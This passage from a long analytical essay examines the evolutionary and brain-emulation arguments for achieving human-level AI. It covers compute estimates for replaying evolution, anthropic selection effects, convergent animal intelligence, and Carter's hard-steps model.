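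Erdil then reduced the figure by about eleven orders of magnitude, because Earth's surface is a hundred times hotter than he had first assumed, each FLOP probably takes hundreds of bit erasures, real systems waste most of their energy, and evolution used only a small part of the total supply. This left 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical limit with the energy efficiency of the human brain and then of the whole human body. Their totals were 6 × 10^40 and 2 × 10^40 FLOP, both slightly below Cotra's.

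These calculations put an upper limit on how much computation animals could have performed. Simulating those animals may take much more. Replaying evolution with each neuron modeled as many compartments would take up to 4 × 10^51 FLOP, over a million times Erdil's limit. The two figures are compatible because such a detailed model does a lot of arithmetic that the animals never had to do.

### Bodies and surroundings

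Both neuron-based estimates leave out the animals' environment. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objected that neurons respond to what an animal senses, so a computer can't work out what they do without also simulating the animal's surroundings. Similarly, to train AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, a computer had to keep track of the board as well as run the program. A commenter in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (KatjaGrace, 2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's book, had already complained that the book's estimate covered only the neurons.

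The computation needed to simulate an environment could range from almost none for a Go board to an enormous amount for a planet. Sempere suggested Minecraft as a low example, which he thought needs about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, and a simulation of the whole Earth as precise as meteorologists' current simulations of the atmosphere as a high one. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated that running the hardware for either of these throughout evolutionary history would add between 5 × 10^27 and 4 × 10^29 FLOP, or more if the atmospheric model had to cover the rest of the planet. Even the larger figure is negligible compared with 10^41 FLOP.

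That comparison makes the environment look too easy to simulate, because Minecraft does not have to track 10^21 animals. If every nematode needed its own Minecraft world, the worlds would take 5 × 10^48 FLOP, 50 million times as much as the brains. Most animals share their surroundings, so the real figure should be far lower, but each animal still needs a simulated body. Modeling a worm's body as 100 segments, each updated 100 times a second with ten operations per update, would take 10^5 FLOP/s, ten times Cotra's estimate for the worm's brain.

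A large brain, by contrast, would take more computation than its surroundings. A human brain at 10^15 FLOP/s would take 2,000 times as much as a whole Minecraft world. Leaving out the surroundings therefore matters most for tiny animals, which make up almost all of Cotra's estimate.

In comments Sempere quotes, Misha Yagudin says the estimate would be accurate enough if the omitted surroundings added 10% to the total. He would be concerned if they took as much computation as the brains, and would call the omission a mistake if they took ten times as much and a disaster if they took 10^10 times as much. The imaginary worm falls into the "mistake" category, but a factor of ten is still small compared with the disagreement over how to model a neuron.

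The limiting case is to simulate everything down to its smallest parts. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, a post by a blogger called Meandering Moose, makes a rough estimate at the level of atoms. As Ahuja and Schmidt reconstruct it, the blogger took 10^10 people with 10^28 atoms each, multiplied by a million to cover other living things and their environment, and allowed one FLOP per atom per second for 10^16 seconds:

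10^10 × 10^28 × 10^6 × 10^16 = 10^60 FLOP

Even this estimate is probably much too low. Sandberg and Bostrom assume in their table that a model of single molecules must update them 10^15 times a second, which would bring the total to at least 10^75 FLOP.

Shulman and Bostrom expect a purpose-built artificial world to work better than a copy of nature. They add that a computer might be able to test an animal's abilities without simulating its whole life. If a one-minute test could replace a month of simulated life, it would cut the computation by a factor of about 40,000. Jennifer Lin, whose review Ahuja and Schmidt also summarise, thought virtual reality was already advanced enough that building a suitable world would not be a technical obstacle, though running it could account for a large share of the computation.

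Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours looking for the least detailed world in which intelligence might evolve, then gave up. They realised that using a smaller world with fewer animals would mean guessing what might be enough for intelligence to evolve, rather than estimating what evolution had done.

### Comparison with AI training

In September 2026, the largest known training run was still that of Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Cotra's total for evolution is 200 trillion times larger. At her rate of 10^25 FLOP/s for all the animals alive at once, 50 seconds of evolution used as much computation as Grok 4's training.

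The largest run of 2026 was probably bigger, because many developers no longer publish enough information for an estimate. Epoch AI's earlier list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP gave no figure for several of the best-known systems, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of its other figures are inferred from test scores, which typically gives an error of about a factor of two. But the largest runs have been growing about fivefold a year, so an extra year of growth would bring the figure to only about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Missing data and errors of this size make little difference to a gap of fourteen orders of magnitude.

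Using every AI chip in the world wouldn't close the gap either. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* puts the world's AI computing power at about 20 million Nvidia H100 equivalents. Each H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP/s, so together they could perform about 6 × 10^29 FLOP in a year. They would need 160 billion years to reach Cotra's total, more than ten times the age of the universe. A straightforward replay of evolution is therefore infeasible, and the argument from evolutionary algorithms can succeed only if engineers find a much more efficient search.

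### The discount for efficiency

Shulman and Bostrom wrote that, for all they knew, avoiding evolution's waste could save "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude" of computation. The table shows how much computation would remain in each case, starting from 3 × 10^44 FLOP for the simplest neurons.

| Saving | Remaining FLOP | Compared with Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 × 10^44 | 6 × 10^17 times as much |
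| 5 orders of magnitude | 3 × 10^39 | 6 × 10^12 times as much |
| 10 orders of magnitude | 3 × 10^34 | 60 million times as much |
| 25 orders of magnitude | 3 × 10^19 | A 17-millionth as much |

Reducing the computation by 5 orders of magnitude would still leave the search infeasible, while reducing it by 25 would let a single H100 finish in about nine hours. The size of the reduction therefore matters more than almost anything else in the calculation, including the number of insects and, for most purposes, the type of neuron.

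We can't learn from biology how much computation would have been enough to evolve intelligence, because biology only records what evolution did. Suppose engineers simulated evolution with 10^12 animals alive at once instead of 10^21. If the search still took the same number of generations, it would need nine orders of magnitude less computation. But a smaller population produces fewer useful mutations in each generation, so the search might take much longer or get stuck. We can't find out which from fossils or genomes, since evolution never ran the same search with a smaller population.

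Possible savings also can't be multiplied together. A one-minute test saves computation if it still identifies the most intelligent animals. But if intelligence helps mainly by letting an animal learn over weeks, the short test might pick animals with fast reflexes instead. Using a smaller population, another way to save computation, would make it harder to recover from such mistakes.

Some of the largest savings in computation may come from methods that evolution never used. Developers of modern AI systems calculate how to adjust every connection strength in an artificial neural network to reduce its errors, then change them all at once, rather than trying random changes. This is a far more efficient way to improve a given network, but a count of insects can't be used to estimate how much more efficient. This method also doesn't help find the network's overall design. Lin suggested estimating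 how many brain designs evolution searched through and how much computation other methods would need to search them, but she pointed out that researchers don't know how to specify that set of designs.

The uncertainty is also a reason not to dismiss the idea completely. In the 2014 discussion KatjaGrace hosted, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that even $500 billion of computing would fall 10 to 20 orders of magnitude short of what Bostrom's figures required. He added that even a 10% chance of such a project being affordable within 20 years would be extremely interesting. Since the required computation might be reduced by 5 orders of magnitude or by 25, a chance of that size is possible, but the uncertainty doesn't establish it.

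### Evidence from systems trained on human text

The AI systems of 2026 can write working software, solve difficult mathematical problems and discuss almost any subject. As far as outsiders can estimate, their training runs used about a hundred-trillionth of Cotra's total. Developers also ran many failed experiments beforehand, but even ten years of computation on all the world's AI chips would total 6 × 10^30 FLOP, ten orders of magnitude below Cotra's 10^41. Evolution's total is therefore an extremely loose upper bound on the computation needed to produce the abilities these systems have.

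Cotra had already made a similar argument about AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. Its training took about 10^23 FLOP, which is less computation than evolution used in a second. If engineers needed as much computation as evolution to reach a given level of ability, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the first animals with neurons, which were probably like tiny jellyfish.

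Language models learn from text written by people, whose brains evolution had already produced. A model can learn a method of proof from a textbook without repeating the centuries of work that went into finding it, or the evolution of animals that could find it. The small amount of computation needed to train a model is evidence that human skills can be acquired with little computation once people have written enough about them. It is much weaker evidence about how much computation it takes to produce intelligence from scratch.

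Language models benefit from the thinking people did to write their training text. According to Cotra, OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, was trained on 300 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. If the writers spent one second on each token and a brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, their brains performed 3 × 10^26 FLOP while writing. That is about 1,000 times as much computation as GPT-3's training, and it leaves out the years in which the writers learned what they knew. It is still far less than the 10^41 FLOP estimated for evolution. The developers mainly benefited from the design of the writers' brains, which they did not have to produce themselves.

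Some programs have learned without human examples. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. But these games are trivial to simulate and their rules determine exactly who has won, while nobody has an equally simple test for general intelligence.

People also learn from much less experience than AI systems do. Cotra calculated that GPT-3 had read for the equivalent of about 100 human lifetimes, counting a lifetime as 32 years, and that AlphaStar had played for 10,000. She suspected that evolution had selected partly for the ability to learn quickly, and that a transformative AI might need it too. If current systems succeed largely by using more data, the small amount of computation used to train them doesn't show how much search it would take to find a brain that learns as efficiently as a child's, though engineers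 might never need such a brain.

All the totals for evolution also cover only one planet. If intelligence evolves on just one in a million planets with life, an engineer who repeated Earth's search once would almost certainly fail, and would need about a million times as much computation to have a good chance of success. That would raise Cotra's total to 10^47 FLOP.

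## What our own existence can show about how hard intelligence was to evolve

Both versions of the evolutionary argument assume that evolution had a reasonable chance of producing human intelligence on a planet like Earth. It did so on the only planet whose history we know, but that may not support this assumption at all, because any observers would find that intelligence had evolved on their own planet, however unlikely that was.

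### Evidence that could only come out one way

In *Observer selection effects*, Sandberg explains biased samples with a story from the Second World War. To decide where to add armour to aircraft, analysts counted the bullet holes in those that had returned from combat. The statistician Abraham Wald advised putting the armour where the returning planes had no holes, because planes hit in those places had not come back and so were missing from the sample.

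An observation selection effect is a bias that arises because observers exist in only some situations. Shulman and Bostrom consider two possibilities. Evolution may lead smoothly to intelligence on most planets with life, or it may need so much luck that it produces intelligence on only one such planet in 10^1000. Either way, every civilisation that studies its own history will find that evolution produced intelligence on its planet.

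Shulman's slides contrast intelligence with sonar. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would expect to live on a planet without it, and we would be here to notice that it was missing. Bats and dolphins have sonar, so it is probably not extremely hard to evolve. We can't reason about intelligence in the same way, because a planet where it never evolved would have nobody to notice.

The selection effect completely hides the odds of intelligence evolving only if the universe is big enough. The observable universe has around 10^24 stars, according to *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021). If nothing existed beyond it, then at odds of one in 10^1000 the universe would almost certainly contain no intelligent life, so our existence would be strong evidence against such odds. But on some cosmological theories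 the universe is infinite, or far larger than the part we can see, and then even something this rare happens somewhere.

### Two rules for reasoning about observers

Philosophers disagree about what people can infer from the fact that they exist. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random sample from all actual observers in your reference class. This is the group you count yourself as belonging to, such as all humans or all intelligent beings that evolved. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), which people usually add to SSA, your existence is a reason to favour hypotheses on which more observers exist.

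Shulman and Bostrom show the difference with an example called God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates 1,000 people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know all this, and you wake up in one of the rooms.

With SSA alone, you should consider heads and tails equally likely before you see your room number. Then you discover that you are in one of the first ten rooms. If the coin landed heads, everyone is in those rooms, but if it landed tails, only 1% of people are. The probability of heads is therefore:

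1 ÷ (1 + 0.01) = 100/101, or about 99%

If you add SIA, you should start by thinking tails is 100 times as likely as heads, because tails creates 100 times as many people. Learning your room number then favours heads by a factor of 100, which cancels the first factor and leaves you considering heads and tails equally likely.

| | SSA alone | SSA with SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Before you see your room number | Equally likely | Tails 100 times as likely |
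| After you find it is between 1 and 10 | Heads 100 times as likely | Equally likely |

Shulman's slides make SIA seem natural by comparing it to a radio show. The host flips a coin, then phones one random listener if it lands heads and 100 if it lands tails. If your phone rings, you should think tails much more likely. Supporters of SIA treat existing like getting the call. But a listener exists whether or not the phone rings, and it is not clear that there were possible people waiting to be created.

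Shulman also mentions betting as a motive for SIA. If everyone in God's Coin Toss bets a dollar on tails at even odds before seeing a room number, the group wins $1,000 on tails and loses $10 on heads, for an average gain of $495 per toss. An opponent can reply that the group profits only because more people collect when the coin lands tails, which does not make tails more likely.

SSA has its own difficulty, because its answer can depend on the choice of reference class. If the class includes only people who already know that they are in the first ten rooms, heads and tails stay equally likely after you discover your room number. With SIA, the choice of reference class makes almost no difference.

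### Why SIA makes intelligence look easy

Suppose someone starts out undecided between Shulman and Bostrom's two possibilities. If she uses SSA and her reference class is evolved intelligent beings, her own existence gives her no reason to prefer either. If she uses SIA, she should consider easy evolution about 10^1000 times as likely, because it produces about 10^1000 times as many planets with observers like her. Even if biologists then found evidence favouring hard evolution by a factor of 10^24, she would still consider easy evolution about 10^976 times as likely.

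The self-indication assumption (SIA) favours hypotheses on which more observers see what we see, so it does not favour the easiest evolution imaginable. On our planet, intelligence took billions of years to appear. If it usually appeared within a few hundred million years, planets like ours might be less common. We also see no aliens, so SIA favours explanations on which civilisations arise often but rarely spread between the stars.

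Shulman and Bostrom add that advanced civilisations might run computer simulations containing huge numbers of people with experiences like ours. Once civilisations are common enough to use most of the available resources for this, making them more common hardly increases the number of such people. SIA is therefore compatible with intelligence evolving several orders of magnitude less often than once per solar system, but not with it evolving in anything like one in 10^1000 solar systems.

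If SIA is right, it settles most of the question without any fossil evidence, and some people count this against it. Shulman and Bostrom point out that, under SIA, anyone who assigns even a tiny probability to an infinite universe full of people like us must become certain of it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues object that SIA can make any bizarre theory look likely if the theory includes enough observers, such as one on which every planet has an unimaginably large number of copies on "other planes".

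Philosophers call a version of this complaint the presumptuous philosopher. In the thought experiment, physicists are about to run an experiment to decide between two theories of the universe, and a philosopher tells them not to bother, because one theory implies far more observers and is therefore almost certainly true. Turchin (2020), in *Presumptuous Philosopher Proves Panspermia*, applies the same reasoning to a real question. He argues that if life can travel between the stars, there could be a billion times as many civilisations, so we probably live in a universe where it can. A critic of SIA would object that this again answers an astronomical question without astronomical evidence.

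One reader of Shulman and Bostrom's paper defended SIA by arguing that the trouble comes from assigning probabilities to infinity. That may explain why SIA implies certainty that the universe is infinite, but the presumptuous philosopher is just as confident when both theories predict finitely many observers and one predicts a trillion times as many as the other. SIA remains a serious position, but an engineer who wants to know how hard intelligence is to design could reasonably want evidence from biology as well.

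### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Under SSA, intelligent animals outside our own line of descent are evidence about how hard intelligence was to evolve. The intelligence of these animals is a case of convergent evolution, the independent appearance of a similar trait in separate lineages. Our ancestors had to evolve everything that human intelligence requires, or we would not exist, but we could have existed without any other animals becoming intelligent.

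The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom describe it as a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Our lineage split from the crows' about 300 million years ago and from the elephants' about 100 million years ago. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants have some sense of number and can recognise themselves in a mirror.

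*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) cites a comparative study of animal intelligence that looked for higher cognitive abilities unique to humans and found none without precursors in other species.

A rough calculation shows how strong this kind of evidence can be. Suppose that a planet with wormlike animals had to wait 100 billion years, on average, for one lineage to become as clever as an octopus or a crow. Our own lineage must have got there early, or nobody would be asking. The chance that at least one other lineage would also do so within 560 million years is:

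1 − e^(−0.56/100) ≈ 0.6%

If the average wait were a billion years, the chance would be 43%. Finding one other clever lineage therefore favours the shorter wait by a factor of about 75. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reason the same way about multicellular life. Biologists think it appeared independently more than 40 times, so it can't be astronomically rare.

Convergent evolution is weaker evidence about luck that all these animals shared. They live on the same planet, and their common ancestor already had a nervous system, which Shulman and Bostrom say evolved only once. The ancestor might also have had some obscure feature that made large brains possible much later. Similarly, many lineages evolved eyes separately, but all those eyes use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had.

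A clever animal's brain could also work in a way that can't be extended to human-level thought. Shulman and Bostrom compare such a brain to a chess program, which beats people at chess but is hard to adapt to anything else. If an octopus's brain is like this, how easily it evolved is little evidence of how hard AI is to build.

*Computation complexity of AGI design*, an online post, describes how a lucky step might be hidden in a brain that otherwise evolved gradually. In this account, the brain starts with an easy module, which natural selection improves a little at a time, and a crude substitute for a hard one. The real hard module later appears by luck, and the easy one connects to it. Other animals could then have good versions of the easy module while lacking what makes humans different. This is only a hypothesis, but studies of crows and octopuses would not refute it.

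No second species has reached human-level intelligence, but this may not be good evidence that the last stretch is difficult, because the first species to get there could stop others from following. Humans have caused many extinctions and already occupy the niche of dominant tool-user. Mills and colleagues suggest that human-like intelligence may have evolved several times among our relatives, with one lineage driving out the others, though researchers still debate whether modern humans wiped out the Neanderthals.

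Convergent evolution makes it unlikely that evolving from a primitive nervous system to a crow's brain took extraordinary luck. That luck could still have been needed earlier, in the design of the first neurons, or later, between apes and humans. Comparing animals doesn't rule out either possibility, but the dates of evolutionary events provide separate evidence.

### Carter and the late arrival of humans

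The physicist Brandon Carter (1983), in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, noticed that evolution took about 4 billion years to produce us, while the Sun's stable lifetime is about 10 billion. One period depends on biology and the other on nuclear physics and gravity, so he saw no reason for them to be within a factor of about two or three of each other.

Carter considered how long evolution would take, on average, to produce a civilisation if nothing cut it short. If the average were much less than the Sun's lifetime of about 10 billion years, we should probably have appeared much earlier. He considered an average close to the Sun's lifetime unlikely in advance, because it would be a coincidence between two unrelated processes, the evolution of life and the ageing of a star. That leaves an average much longer than the Sun's lifetime. On most planets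 the star would burn out before a civilisation evolved, and the rare civilisations that did appear would usually do so after a large part of the available time had passed, as we did.

He concluded that civilisations like ours are probably very rare. His argument depends heavily on his remark that it is hard to think of a reason for our arrival to have been greatly delayed.

### Why all hard steps look alike

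Carter went on to model evolution as a series of steps. He ignored the easy ones, which happen quickly, and kept the hard steps, evolutionary transitions whose expected waiting time exceeds the period for which a planet is habitable. Suppose there are n of them, they must happen in order, and step i happens at a constant average rate λ_i once the previous steps are complete. If the expected waits are much longer than the time t available, the chance of completing all n steps by time t is approximately:

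P(t) ≈ λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λ_n × t^n ÷ n!

The factor t^n is there because each of the n steps can happen at any moment in a period of length t. The n! is there because only one of the n! possible orders is the right one. Now suppose that the planet stays habitable for a period T. Observers exist only on planets that finish by T, so we have to divide by the chance of finishing by then:

P(t) ÷ P(T) = (t/T)^n

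If two hard steps in the evolution of intelligence each became 1,000 times slower, intelligence would evolve on one-millionth as many planets, but on those planets the steps would happen at the same times as before. The timing is therefore evidence of how many hard steps there were, but not of how hard they were.

The economist Robin Hanson explains this with locks, in a passage that Shulman and Bostrom quote. Someone has an hour to pick five locks by trial and error, with expected times of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. You hear about the attempt only if all five locks open. In one successful run, the times were about 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. You can guess which two locks were easiest, but the other three look alike. Even if one of them normally took a million years, its average time in successful runs would still be 0.2 or 0.3 hours.

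The time left at the end is also, on average, about as long as each hard step. With n hard steps, the habitable period T divides into n + 1 roughly equal parts, so the expected time left is T ÷ (n + 1).

When Carter wrote, astronomers expected Earth to remain habitable for several billion more years, which suggested only one or two hard steps. Later climate models cut this to about one billion years, because the Sun is slowly getting brighter. Take a habitable period of 5.5 billion years, of which 4.4 billion have passed and 1.1 billion remain. The chance of finishing at least this early with seven hard steps is:

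(4.4/5.5)^7 = 0.8^7 ≈ 21%

| Number of hard steps | Share of successful planets that finish this early | Average time left (billion years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 64% | 1.8 |
| 4 | 41% | 1.1 |
| 7 | 21% | 0.7 |
| 14 | 4% | 0.4 |
| 100 | 2 in 10 billion | 0.05 |

A four-step model fits best because it predicts exactly the 1.1 billion years we seem to have left. Watson (2008), in *Implications of an Anthropic Model of Evolution for Emergence of Complex Life*, also gives four as a best guess and thinks there were fewer than ten. Carter raised his estimate in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007). The timing is strong evidence against hundreds of steps, but weak evidence for choosing between two and seven.

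This matters for AI because it limits how much recent evolution could have depended on luck. If there were seven hard steps and the last one produced human intelligence, then in the model the other six are scattered at random over the preceding 4.4 billion years. The chance that any of them falls in the six million years since our lineage split from that of chimpanzees is less than 1%. It is therefore very unlikely that getting from apes to humans took a long series of lucky accidents.

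There could still be one hard step between apes and humans, and because the rates cancel out, it could be arbitrarily improbable. But some hard steps would not be an obstacle for engineers. Shulman's slides give the example of multicellular bodies, which AI developers do not need because they already have computers.

Evolutionary dead ends could also hide some of the luck behind our existence. Suppose nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but the first kind to appear usually can't develop into anything human-like and prevents better kinds from evolving. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this would make intelligent life rarer without changing when it appears on the planets where it does.

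### Putting odds on the steps

Carter's argument leads to the conclusion that civilisations are rare, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried to calculate how rare. They chose up to four transitions: the origin of life, of complex cells like those of animals and plants, of sexual reproduction, and of human intelligence. They assigned starting probabilities to the expected wait for each, updated them on the dates in the fossil record, and corrected for the fact that only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to study fossils.

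For each wait, they allowed anything from 10^-14 to 10^10 billion years, with every order of magnitude equally likely. The table shows how the fossil dates changed their estimate of the chance that a planet like Earth completes all the transitions in time.

| Transitions included | Probability that the chance is above 1%: before and after the data | Probability that it is below 1 in 10^24: before and after the data |
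|---|---|---|
| Life and intelligence | 42%, then 2.6% | 6%, then 32% |
| Also complex cells | 27%, then 0.2% | 16%, then 70% |
| Also sexual reproduction | 18%, then 0.03% | 29%, then 89% |

Fossil dates can rule out very short average waits for an evolutionary transition, but not very long ones. A transition that took a billion years probably does not have an average wait of a few million. But observers only exist on planets where the transitions they needed happened in time, however unlikely those transitions were. The dates therefore leave open the possibility that intelligence was very hard to evolve.

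This makes the result depend heavily on the longest wait assumed possible at the start. In the model with three transitions, lowering that limit to about 40 billion years gives a 10% probability that a planet has more than a one-in-ten chance of success. Lowering it to about 6 billion years raises that probability to 50%. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such limits unreasonably strict. They point out that a transition that needed 100 yes-or-no features to be right at the same time would have 2^100, or about 10^30, combinations to try.

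We don't know whether human intelligence needed a rare combination of genes that were useless separately. Some linguists think the ability to build sentences inside other sentences arose suddenly, which might have required such a combination. Others think it evolved gradually, like the eye, with each improvement helping its owner. If so, natural selection could have kept every partial success, and estimating the difficulty from the number of possible gene combinations would greatly exaggerate it.

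The calculation also includes steps, such as the origin of life, whose difficulty doesn't matter to the evolutionary argument. If life begins on only one planet in 10^30 but usually leads to intelligence once animals exist, civilisations are extremely rare, but the argument for AI is no weaker. These results are therefore much weaker evidence about how hard it is to design a mind than about how rare alien civilisations are.

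The hard-steps model can be tested on red dwarfs, small stars that last about a trillion years. If their planets were as suitable for life as Earth, the extra time would make a civilisation more likely by a factor of about (1,000/5)^n, where n is the number of hard steps. This factor is 40,000 for two steps and 1.6 billion for four. Red dwarfs also make up about three-quarters of ordinary stars, so a typical civilisation should orbit one. Ours doesn't, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues predict that something makes planets around red dwarfs more than 10,000 times less suitable for complex life. Evidence that these planets are hospitable would count against the model.

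### A planet that was not ready

Mills and colleagues offer the reason for delay that Carter couldn't think of. They argued in *Science Advances* in 2025 that Earth was unsuitable for animals and humans for most of its history. The atmosphere has had enough oxygen for humans for only about the last 800 million years. If each important transition happened soon after conditions allowed it, humans arrived late because suitable conditions took a long time to develop, and no transition had to be improbable.

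Mills and colleagues also challenge the other main reason for believing in hard steps, that certain transitions seem to have happened only once. A transition might have happened several times but left only one surviving lineage. For example, plants and algae inherited their light-harvesting structures from bacteria that an ancestor absorbed over a billion years ago, and biologists long thought this had happened only once. Then they found that an amoeba, *Paulinella chromatophora*, had acquired similar structures from other bacteria about 100 million years ago. Only three species of this kind are known. Mills and colleagues think that if these species had lived and died out a billion years ago, palaeontologists would almost certainly not have recognised what they were.

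The first success can also prevent a second. Early photosynthetic bacteria may have outcompeted any later rivals before the rivals had perfected their chemistry. They also filled the air with oxygen, which destroyed the conditions in which life had begun and made it hard for life to begin again.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested a version of the oxygen explanation. In one calculation, they made the last two transitions impossible until oxygen levels rose and vertebrates reached the land. This made fast transitions look more likely, but over 60% of the probability still went to cases where intelligent life had less than one chance in 10^12 of appearing. They also argued that a theory like that of Mills and colleagues must explain why the delays were about as long as the planet's habitable lifetime, and they considered chance the simplest explanation.

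That reply has some force, but less than it seems. Suppose oxygen could have taken anything from 10 million to 100 billion years to build up, with each order of magnitude equally likely. The chance of a delay between 0.55 and 5.5 billion years would then be one in four, so the coincidence would not need much explaining. The 60% figure also has the same weakness as the other results, because it depends on allowing waits of up to 10^10 billion years.

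Shulman and Bostrom note that fixed delays, such as those caused by a slow environment, also lower the limit on the number of hard steps. If evolution had to wait two billion years for oxygen, all the hard steps happened within 2.4 of the remaining 3.5 billion years. The chance of completing seven hard steps that early would then be 7% rather than 21%.

Mills and colleagues say they have found a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, but they don't claim to have disproved it. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) discusses their alternative but still treats the genetic code and symbolic language as bottlenecks, which are close to the two candidates Carter named in 1983. If Mills and colleagues are right, our late arrival is no longer evidence that intelligence is rare. Nor would it be evidence that intelligence is easy to evolve, because a final step could still have been a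 fluke on a planet that was ready for it.

### How large the correction could be

If only one planet in N produces intelligence, the simplest correction to Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP is to multiply it by N. The online post *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* examines how much this possibility weakens her estimate.

In a discussion of *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, its author agreed that multiplying by N is probably too pessimistic and that the computation needed should grow more slowly than N. The hard-steps model helps explain why. An engineer can keep a simulation running past the point when a real planet's star would have burned out, so progress on early steps is not lost.

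Suppose that two equally hard steps have happened since the first neurons, where Cotra's estimate begins. If each has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening in the period she counted, the chance that both happen in order within that period is about one in two million. But the expected time to complete both is only about 2,000 times that period, because the first step doesn't have to be repeated while waiting for the second. So if the chance of completing both within the period is one in N, the computation needed grows roughly with the square root of N. With a single hard step, there is no earlier progress to keep, and the computation grows in proportion to N.

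| Chance of success in one run of Earth's history since the first neurons | Total FLOP with one hard step | Total FLOP with two equally hard steps |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 1 | 10^41 | 10^41 |
| 1 in 10^6 | 10^47 | About 10^44 |
| 1 in 10^12 | 10^53 | About 10^47 |
| 1 in 10^24 | 10^65 | About 10^53 |

These figures assume that the steps happen at constant rates, that the simulation copies nature's population sizes, and that engineers do nothing to speed the steps up. The correction leaves out any luck needed before the first neurons evolved, because Cotra's simulation starts with animals that already have them. If all the hard steps came before neurons, the correction is close to zero, however rare civilisations are.

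According to the discussion of the post, the main obstacle to choosing a row of the table is that nobody knows N. In an infinite universe N could be arbitrarily large, and a slower rate of growth does not help if N has no limit. SIA would supply a limit, probably of several orders of magnitude, because it implies that intelligence is almost certainly not extremely rare. Under SSA, the evidence from octopuses and crows makes a large correction unlikely for the period between early nervous systems and clever animals. No comparable evidence limits the correction for a single lucky step between apes and humans, or for a lucky feature of the first neurons that a simulation might omit.

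## How the two arguments depend on each other

The observation selection effect that weakens the evolutionary argument does not weaken the emulation argument. Even if intelligence evolves on only one planet in 10^1000, it evolved on this one, and engineers have billions of brains to copy.

The evolutionary argument can also hold if emulation fails. If preserved tissue did not contain enough information to determine how its synapses behave, no scan could become a working model. The argument from problem difficulty would still stand, because it is about whether engineers can find a design by any method. The machine they built might be nothing like a person. Shulman and Bostrom think AI is unlikely to be uniformly human-level, except perhaps through close emulation, because software already outperforms people in many fields.

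Two arguments for the same conclusion are worth more if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each has a 40% chance of failing. If the failures are unrelated, the chance that both fail is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. Now suppose instead that there is a 20% chance that an assumption behind both arguments is false, and that otherwise each fails independently with a probability of 25%. Each still has a 40% chance of failing, but the chance that both fail is higher:

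0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 25%

The percentages are invented, but the two arguments do share assumptions.

### What they share

Both arguments assume that people can reproduce whatever makes brains intelligent. If brains relied on a process that no digital computer could compute, an emulation would fail, and so would a genetic algorithm that tested simulated brains. The argument from problem difficulty might still succeed, since engineers could build a device that used the same process.

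The level of detail also affects both arguments. If simulating a neuron takes c FLOP/s, running a human brain takes 8.6 × 10^10 × c FLOP/s. Replaying evolution takes 10^25 × c FLOP/s for a billion years of simulated time, on Shulman and Bostrom's count of neurons. When we divide one by the other, c cancels:

10^25 × 10^9 years ÷ (8.6 × 10^10) ≈ 10^23 years

Replaying evolution therefore takes as much computation as running one human brain for about 10^23 years, however detailed the simulated neurons are. If a more realistic neuron model takes ten million times as much computation, so do both the emulation and the replay.

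### Four cases

The table combines the open questions of how much detail brain models need and how easily intelligence evolves. "Coarse" means the simplest neurons, and "fine" means neurons with 10,000 compartments each. "Easy" means that one replay of evolution would be enough. "Hard" means that a single lucky step after the first neurons happens on one planet in a million, so engineers should expect to need about a million replays.

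| Detail needed | Evolving intelligence | Running one brain (FLOP/s) | Copying a brain | Search by replaying evolution (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | Easy | 10^14 | Wiring and synapse strengths might be enough | 3 × 10^44 |
| Coarse | Hard | 10^14 | The same | 3 × 10^50 |
| Fine | Easy | 10^21 | Also needs the properties of each part of each neuron | 4 × 10^51 |
| Fine | Hard | 10^21 | The same | 4 × 10^57 |

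Both arguments are strongest if coarse detail is enough and intelligence evolves easily. Existing chips could then run a model of a human brain, though its memory requirements would take about 20,000 of them. The main obstacles to copying a brain would be the cost of scanning and the difficulty of inferring synapse strengths from images. A straightforward replay of evolution would still be infeasible, but engineers would have some reason to expect to find a design with less computation.

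If coarse detail is enough to emulate a brain but intelligence is hard to evolve, emulation is just as feasible as it would be if intelligence were easy to evolve. Engineers would have billions of working brains to copy, even though they might never find such a design by searching. Copying has its greatest advantage over designing in this case, and someone who relied only on the evolutionary argument would be most misled.

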